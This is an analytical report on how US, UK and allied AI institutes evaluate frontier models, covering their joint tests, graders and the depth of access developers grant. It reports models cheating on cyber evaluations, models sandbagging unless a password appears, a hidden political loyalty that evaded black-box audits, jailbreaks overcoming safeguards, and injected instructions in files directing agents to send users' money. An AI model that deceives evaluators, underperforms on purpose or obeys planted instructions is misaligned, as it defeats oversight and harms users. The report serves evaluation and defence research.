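All the published biology results come from US AISI, since UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in experimental procedures. Human experts with doctoral-level training had also answered the questions. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than the experts on cloning problems, procedures and scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences when US AISI gave it a Python interpreter with biology software. o1's results were similar, although it remained a little below the experts on sequences. It matched them on the 33 cloning questions when scored on its most common answer over 20 attempts.

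US AISI also checked whether the models were benefiting from the multiple-choice format. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions to remove the answer options, and most models' scores fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. This work is careful, but it doesn't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's scores related to real-world risks, and recommended laboratory uplift studies.

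In the software tests, US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. A score of 0% means no improvement and 100% matches the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in the first report and 49% in the second, where o1 scored 48%. The first average covers nine tasks. The second report's text also refers to nine, but its detailed results omit one about house prices, so its average covers eight. The missing task does not explain the fall, since Sonnet averaged 58% on the other eight in the first report. US AISI also gave the agents more messages and attempts in the second round, which should have raised scores if it had any effect. The unexplained nine-point fall on the same eight tasks is another reason not to read much into small gaps.

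UK AISI's software tests ranged from repairing broken servers to finding information on the web. It had adapted just over half of its task families from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 66% of software engineering attempts in the first report and 67% in the second, compared with 50% for o1 in the second. In one family of tasks, which required the agent to notice when its tools were giving wrong answers, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The trouble with tool calls is a more plausible explanation for this gap than such a large drop in capability between OpenAI's models. If so, the result shows how much a fault in an early version can distort a pre-release test.

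The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's refusals, led it to help with most harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI found that several basic, known attacks still worked, and judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. In one test, the share of harmful agent tasks that Sonnet went along with rose from 13% to 84%. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so the result reflects the state of the field more than a particular failure by Anthropic.

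Scoring the answers also tested the evaluators. Both institutes used language models as graders because there were too many responses for people to read. UK AISI staff checked at least 80 randomly chosen responses for most combinations of model, attack and question set, and agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time. US AISI adjusted its grader against 50 responses that staff had scored by hand. The final version gave the same score on 32 of them and was within one point on 47. However, staff had scored these responses without a written rubric, so the adjustments fitted the grader to their intuitions.

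To grade the answers, US AISI used a version of the upgraded Sonnet that does not refuse requests, which Anthropic has never made public. An ordinary model might have declined to grade the most harmful answers. The announcement of the August 2024 agreements did not mention this kind of access, so the technical report is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to share with the government.

### What the reports show about the testers

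Britain's 32 private hacking tasks are the clearest sign of capacity in either report. They could be designed around plausible kinds of misuse, and their answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. UK AISI found that Sonnet scored slightly lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. That could mean the model had seen some public answers in training, but the two sets of tasks also differed in content and were too small to settle the question.

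US AISI, which was less than a year old, used public benchmarks for all of its main tests. Once a model is released, anyone with a paid account and some skill can run these benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence of a special government capability. But US AISI also fixed bugs, rewrote unclear instructions, added tools and read logs to find out why agents had failed. Public tests also let outside researchers check the results, whereas they cannot check how hard the British institute's private tasks are.

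The Americans' own advantage was help from other government agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, read records of o1's attempts at Cybench and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might manage in real operations. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In the Sonnet report a month earlier, US AISI had credited no other agency. Few evaluators outside government could call on the NSA for this, so its help counts in favour of American capacity, although the institutes did not publish what the specialists concluded. The Home Office gave Britain some similar help by suggesting questions for a private set on criminal activity.

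Reading the records matters because a flag shows only whether an agent reached the end, not whether a failed agent was close or a successful one took a shortcut that would not work on a real target. This has become more important since 2024. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

UK AISI also had people work with the upgraded Sonnet on hacking tasks that it had failed alone, to see how much help it needed. In one task, the model kept finding two of three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the most important one, even with hints. In another, it could not write a working attack even when given the right strategy and part of the code. These results are more informative than a failed unaided attempt, since many real attackers could give a model a hint. UK AISI reported no such exercise for o1 and wrote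 that manual probing would have produced more insight given more time, so its testers evidently had the skill for this work but not always the time.

Money was another limit. Ten attempts at each of 40 challenges meant 400 attempts per model, or 2,000 for the five models in the o1 report, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Both institutes still spent far less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, and they acknowledged that the results might understate what the models could do. The cap on messages probably made little difference for the upgraded Sonnet, because halving it to 50 lowered the success rate on Cybench by less than one percentage point. But o1 was still solving new challenges late in its budget, after the other models had levelled off, so its scores are best read as a minimum. In 2026 UK AISI found more generally that raising such caps changes how capable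 a model appears.

The tests could not have measured the abilities of a model that was much better at hacking. Most of the British challenges were at the two lowest skill levels. Only two required an expert, and none required the skills of a government's own hackers. UK AISI did not test social engineering or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and it said that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. The lack of harder challenges mattered little in 2024, when the models failed most of the apprentice tasks, but the same set would soon have been too easy.

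The institutes were open about their mistakes. UK AISI disclosed that it had not run some software tasks on Sonnet the planned number of times, and that it might have recorded some technical failures as model failures. An evaluator that reports such problems is easier to trust than one that reports none. The reports are also detailed enough for readers to find mistakes the institutes missed, such as the two scores for o1.

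Both reports have a disclaimer that the results are not "an indication of whether any evaluated AI system" is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes described their findings as preliminary and partial, and the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. A joint evaluation therefore does not mean that two governments approved a model, or that the model is safer than one that was not jointly evaluated.

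### The joint reports that followed

The institutes planned more joint exercises, and in the Sonnet report they also promised more extensive tests after release. Excluding exercises with other countries, UK AISI's list of its posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, has only one later joint report with the Americans on a particular model, the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and was about to publish its weights, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation. As far as the public record shows, the Sonnet and o1 reports are still the only joint US–UK reports on unreleased models.

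The two countries continued to work together, however. The detailed accounts of their security work with OpenAI and Anthropic, published in September 2025, came from the companies. UK AISI directed readers to these posts, which included OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A developer has good reason to publish the flaws it has fixed and less reason to publish the others, so these accounts do not replace a report by the testers.

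UK AISI also continued to publish on its own. Its posts include alignment tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. Britain at least was running harder tests than before, but the number of joint reports on unreleased models fell from two in 2024 to none in 2025 or the first ten months of 2026. Someone using that number to measure testing capacity would conclude that both countries had lost theirs.

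The Kimi K3 assessment shows some of that progress. In its main benchmark, models try to turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, full control over what code the target runs, while the strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. They reported 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide as the error bars of 2024. The results appear under both institutes' names, with no indication of which one ran which test. The assessment is therefore more of a joint product than the 2024 reports, but unlike them, it can't be used to compare the two countries.

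## Joint testing exercises among many national institutes

The United States and Britain also test models as part of a larger group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of the group's long-term priorities. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the network as the latest of several bodies to drop the word. In July 2026 the network still listed the same ten members. Germany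 was not among them, although it had decided in June to create an institute, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Each was mainly meant to work out how several governments can test a model together, so the results are better evidence about the testers than about the models.

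### The pilot and the multilingual exercise

American, British and Singaporean teams ran the pilot in October and November 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights. They knew some of their public tests were probably too easy for it, but they wanted to compare procedures. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams then shared their code and read each other's logs. They had used different rules for picking the final answer out of the model's text and different limits on its length. After they resolved these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

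A reading test produced a larger gap, which did not come from an error. The model scored 73.3% in Britain's run, 77.5% in Singapore's and 82.7% in the American one. The American team had spent more time on its prompt and had told the model to reason step by step. Elicitation alone therefore changed the score by more than nine points, nearly as much as the gap between o1 and the upgraded Sonnet on Cybench in the US–UK reports.

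The network published its next exercise in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Singapore and Japan led tests of whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would handle harmful requests safely in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin, and members had their own speakers of each language review the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that reviewers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

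An automated grader, like those in the US–UK tests, also marked the results. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It had often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

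Britain led a smaller cybersecurity part, running Mistral Large on Cybench and a private French benchmark. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them much of the work they had faced in November to reconcile results.

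### Agents, fraud and leaks in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

Singapore's strand tested two models as agents, with 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each language. The languages were the same as in February, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a risk the agent had to notice, such as a password in a batch of tweets it was asked to post.

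*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. The larger, closed-weight model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task. Each model made only one run per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

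These pass rates are also hard to interpret because an agent can pass because it is incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi and many of their tool calls failed. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi.

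Faulty translation could lower a score too. Translators had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate, and a tool could fail if a name in the task no longer matched the name in the code. South Korea's institute made the most useful comparison between languages by matching 239 attempts in English with attempts at the same tasks in Korean. Fifty passed in English and failed in Korean, while nine did the reverse. This difference is unlikely to be chance, although translation faults may account for some of it.

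Two automated graders also marked the attempts. On average, they disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and they did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some errors were much larger than these averages. Japan's institute compared one grader with human reviewers on the 25 innocent but risky requests in English. The humans passed 17 of one model's attempts and seven of the other's. The grader passed 17 and 18, which hid a large difference in safety between the models. On 25 tasks with hidden instructions, the grader was too strict, passing seven attempts by a model when the humans had passed 21.

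### How settings changed the cybersecurity results

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The testers began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one of the agents' tools made a clear difference. The agents often worked around a missing tool, for instance by running system commands from inside a Python program. Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit brought almost no extra successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit, as o1's late successes on Cybench in 2024 also suggest.

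Temperature controls how random a model's output is. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, while Model F's results changed little. The report's closing recommendations instead describe Model F as the sensitive one, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Several separate analyses in the body of the report point to Model E, so the mistake is probably in the recommendations.

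The testers also found faults in the test environments, such as missing files and failed internet connections. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one InterCode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The models could have solved many of the affected tasks another way, but the faults probably still lowered their scores.

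### What access the exercises required

None of these exercises seems to have needed privileged access. The models in the pilot, the February exercise and the July cybersecurity strand all had published weights. Singapore's strand included a closed model, which Seah and colleagues do not name. It was probably available to anyone through a commercial API, since they mention no special arrangement with its developer and South Korea also ran it, five times at each of 11 temperatures.

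Participation in these exercises is therefore evidence of skill and coordination. It does not show whether a developer would trust the institute with an unreleased model, or whether the institute could get one in time.

### What each country did

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records each member's role, based on the published reports. The table shows the roles in July 2025.

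| Member | Part in the design | Ran models | Translated and reviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led fraud and leaks | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Led cybersecurity | Yes | None recorded |
| France | Supplied tasks, added metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Added metrics | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Designed its own variations | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | None recorded | Yes | None recorded |
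| Kenya | Wrote tasks | None recorded | Yes |
| Japan | None recorded | None recorded | Yes |
| Canada | None recorded | None recorded | Yes |

Running models is the role closest to a pre-deployment evaluation. It takes computing power, and engineers who can tell a weak model from a broken test. This makes the EU's entry the most informative in the table. The EU had no agreement with any developer, but the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that AI Office staff ran the cybersecurity tests. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand access to models, which is much more useful to an office that can already run an evaluation.

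Designing tasks shows that an institute understands how people might misuse a model. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with references to M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there. A test written in London or Singapore might well have left M-Pesa out. However, contributions described as new tasks can involve quite different work. UK AISI credits both France and Kenya with new tasks and tools, but the 13 tasks listed as France's contribution came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark.

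Translation is weaker evidence because a government can hire translators, although translating a tool's code without breaking it takes some technical skill. Reviewing outputs is stronger evidence. Kenya's reviewers disagreed with the automated graders on roughly 40% of the Kiswahili attempts, so the scores for that language would have been of little use without the reviewers. But the reviewers did not need computing power or access to the models, because Singapore ran the tests and sent them the results.

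Published accounts differ on who led the joint testing. Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain, while the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan.

### Do smaller institutes gain capacity?

The best evidence that joint exercises build testing capacity is how participants' roles changed. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had no recorded model runs in February 2025, but all three ran models in July. Kenya reviewed answers in February, and in July it also wrote tasks. In December 2025, Adam Beaumont, the interim director of UK AISI, said the network would focus on helping partners develop rigorous ways of testing.

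But five months is a short time to learn to evaluate agents, and some of these institutes may simply have been given a larger role. Other institutes' roles shrank. Japan ran its own tests in February and none in July, though it presumably still could. The United States helped lead the pilot, only gave comments in February and was absent in July, yet the July testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, a contribution that a list of participants would not show.

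A list of participants can also overstate a country's contribution. The pilot's report names three leads and credits the other members only with "input", and for the February exercise the EU and the United States are recorded only as commenting on the work. Counting participants would give them the same credit as Singapore, which ran the tests in every language and wrote the reviewers' guide.

Adan and colleagues raise the more serious objection that taking part does not by itself give an institute control over an evaluation. Kenya contributed a good deal, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. The published record contains no model runs by Kenya and gives it no right to repeat or continue the tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

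Canada has no recorded model runs either, so lack of money is not a full explanation. Adan and colleagues accept that both countries may have chosen their roles, and that a report may omit some of a participant's work. Still, the evidence that the exercises build capacity is much stronger for writing tasks and reviewing outputs than for running an evaluation alone. If Kenya or Canada ran and published an evaluation by itself, that would be far stronger evidence than its name on another joint report.

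### The network in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026. The network had turned to written guidance instead. In February its members announced that they agreed on principles of reproducibility and transparency, and on the need for clear objectives, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). In July they met in Seoul, around the time they completed their first best-practice document.

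The document is for evaluators outside government. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its subjects, which include comparable settings, elicitation, logs and debugging, all of which had caused trouble in the joint exercises. Individual members also published papers, Canada's institute on what information evaluators should share and France's on what to test first when time, computing power and access are limited. The members planned to agree on further guidance, particularly on agents.

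## What evaluators can find through an API and with deeper access

The international exercises used models that anyone could download or pay to query, so they could not show what a developer's cooperation adds to a test. What cooperation adds depends on the kind of access the developer gives.

### The grades of access

The case for deeper access predates the American memoranda. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box access, in which evaluators cannot see a model's internals, because such methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues build on that work with a detailed catalogue of the access a developer can offer.

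The shallowest level of access is the public API, which evaluators can use only once the model is released. It shows what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. But the results reflect both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and limits on the number of requests may prevent evaluators from running enough tests. API access before release has the same limitations, but it lets evaluators warn the developer of dangers while there is still time to change the model or delay the release.

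Evaluators don't have to interpret refusals when they test a model with its safeguards off. The developer provides a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and switches off the filters on inputs and outputs. The AI Security Institute asks for this version alongside the one the public will get, because comparing them shows how much protection the safeguards add.

The full reasoning text that a model writes before its answer can help explain a result by showing that the model misread the task, held back, or succeeded by a shortcut. Output probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs dozens of attempts to find that out, while one who sees the probabilities needs a single query. Probabilities are less useful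 for a long hacking task, which an agent can complete in many ways.

Fine-tuning lets evaluators find out what a model could do if someone trained it further. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model, or when its weights are public or might leak. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove.

Internal documents and conversations with the developer's staff help evaluators decide where to look. A description of the training data suggests what the model may have learned, and evaluators can compare their test results with the company's own. Some problems are very hard to find without this kind of information. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment in which black-box tests could not detect a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless the testers knew which politician, but a check of the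 training data found the examples that had caused the loyalty.

The deepest level of access gives evaluators the weights, or tools to read and alter the model's internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can then look for abilities or intentions that no prompt has revealed. They can train small detectors, called probes, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text.

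### Attempts, time and query limits

Evaluators also need enough attempts to see an ability that appears only occasionally. Under the formula behind the Pass@10 scores in the US–UK reports, a model that succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, ten attempts reveal the ability 18% of the time and 200 attempts reveal it 98% of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence of safety, because even a model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

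Suppose an institute has 40 tasks, each attempt takes an hour, and the developer allows ten attempts to run at once. In a week of continuous testing, the institute can make 1,680 attempts, or 42 per task. If the model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, the institute has a 57% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. In four weeks, it can make 168 attempts per task, which raises the chance to 97%. If staff spend the first three days repairing prompts and test environments, the chance falls to 38% with one week of access and 95% with four.

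Evaluators may realistically have only a week to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

Safeguards make an ability much harder to detect. If they block 95% of attempts at random, a model that would otherwise succeed 2% of the time succeeds only 0.1% of the time, and 200 attempts have only an 18% chance of revealing the ability. Evaluators would need about 4,000 attempts to get back to the 98% chance that 200 attempts give without safeguards. Turning the safeguards off therefore helps as much in this case as making twenty times as many queries, and it takes the evaluators almost no time.

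These figures assume that attempts are independent. If a tool is broken or the prompt is misleading, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and the evaluators learn little more from 200 failures than from one.

### Experiments that compare kinds of access

The clearest measurements come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included researchers at UK AISI. The team applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to try to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved the model at several stages and added one public version, for a total of 65 models, then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 kinds of attack. Five changed only the input, which is possible through an API, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice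 biology test for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Method used to remove the knowledge | Score before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
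| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator with only API access would have concluded that representation rerouting worked, because the model scored little better than random guessing and the best of five attacks raised its score by two percentage points. Nearly all the knowledge remained, as an evaluator who could alter the model would have found. The researchers' fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The tamper-resistant model resisted attack best, but it had also lost much of its fluency in writing.

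Skilled prompting slightly narrowed the gap between input attacks and fine-tuning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Compared with UK AISI's own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the other researchers, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models and worse on the other five.

All 65 models derive from one small model with deliberately suppressed knowledge, so the gap might be smaller or larger for a frontier system. A score after fine-tuning can also overstate the immediate danger. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and no customer can fine-tune it, the 66% score is closer to what a thief could get from a stolen copy than to what a user could get today.

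Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic studied it as a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

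In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe the models' activations, but could not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it judged one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average result from flipping a coin.

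Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. However, honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. For a government that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, the restored score may be enough. But the researchers had trained the models to underperform, and they warn that this kind of sandbagging may be easier to undo than a strategy a model develops by itself.

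In the sandbagging contest, a worked example helped only if it came from a task on which the model was underperforming, and training the models to stop refusing did not help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) had earlier found that a few good demonstrations, even from a restricted domain, often recovered hidden abilities. If the contest result holds more widely, a team that wants to uncover a hidden ability in virology will need someone who can write a correct answer to a virology problem.

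Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss dangers or overestimate them. The experiments support the claim about missed dangers well, but the claim about overestimates rests mostly on the reasoning that evaluators with more time can repeat a surprising result and those with more information can interpret it better. This is plausible, but three of the blue team's four mistakes in the first phase were false alarms, even though the team could see the models' activations. The team did not know how the red team had trained the models, and a description of the training might have explained the odd behaviour. Internal documents may therefore prevent more false alarms than access to activations does.

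### Access levels and the European Code

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. AL2 and AL3 each include everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early API with safeguards off, full reasoning text, versions from earlier in training | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, scores from safety filters | Full access to activations, custom training methods, direct access to filters |
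| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of internal results and safeguards | Detailed test methods, tool settings | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

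AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call "black-box" access, includes much more than an ordinary API and more than many evaluators get. According to them, outside evaluators get inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. Developers have at times provided parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and output probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues think the whole level is feasible. They know of no outside evaluator that has tried white-box methods, which use full access to a model's internals, on a closed model. However, they worked from public documents, so they may have missed confidential arrangements with governments.

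Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The code recognizes three standards: best practice, which developers generally accept; the state of the art, which goes beyond that; and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes AL1 the minimum for a company that has signed the code.

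They base part of their argument for that minimum on the code's rules for monitoring after release, which require developers to give outside evaluators the reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They argue that the same access before release should create similar costs and security risks, so developers should grant it then too.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), supports this reading more directly but leaves developers more discretion. Under it, evaluation teams should get "adequate access", including "as appropriate" activations, output probabilities, reasoning text and the least restricted version of the model. These appear in a single list, which does not rank activations above reasoning text, and a developer could argue that any of them is inappropriate in a particular case. The chapter also gives 20 business days as an example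 of a suitable period for most risks, whereas Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement.

Because the minimum is tied to accepted practice, companies that all offer little access help keep the standard low. However, the code calls for more time than companies have usually given. Its 20 business days are about the same as the 30-calendar-day maximum in the 2026 American framework.

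Under the code, developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators. These can be private firms, and the code gives governments no right to this access. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and find none. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, so a company may comply with the AI Act in another way.

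### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes

The developers' accounts from September 2025 describe deep access for governments in the most detail. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI, the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI turned off individual protections on request, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for tests based on UK AISI's findings.

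UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some concerned universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and others concerned settings that let harmful material through unchecked. OpenAI changed its software and how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

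Working with OpenAI, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

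Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes also received models with every degree of protection from none to full, design documents, records of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, and one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

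In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was AL1 access with parts of AL2. It lasted about three months, longer than they thought any developer had allowed, although UK AISI worked with OpenAI on a series of changing prototypes rather than one finished model.

Both companies credit deeper access for much of the success, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the access it received "necessary" for the work. But neither company compared the results with those of a team that had only an API, so it is unclear from their accounts how many of the flaws such a team would have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would be much harder to find without the institute's access and expertise. Such a flaw is less urgent than one any customer could discover, but a patient attacker might still find it.

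### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting deeper access. Storing the weights on a government's computers creates another copy that someone could steal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that experts already thought a determined state could steal weights from the companies. Some shallower access can also expose secrets, since outsiders can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its output probabilities. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, or leak a working jailbreak.

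Access also takes staff time, since company employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A long testing period may delay the release or force evaluators to test a version that differs from the final one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it did not know how to decide whether a model was similar enough.

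Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can use many of the deeper methods remotely, through an API that exposes some of the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also work in a secure room at the company, after background checks and with an escort. The developer can give each person an account that expires and allows only the access the job requires, and can log who connected and what they did. Non-disclosure agreements bar evaluators from sharing what they remember. To save staff time, a company can appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation and use standard terms instead of negotiating new ones each time.

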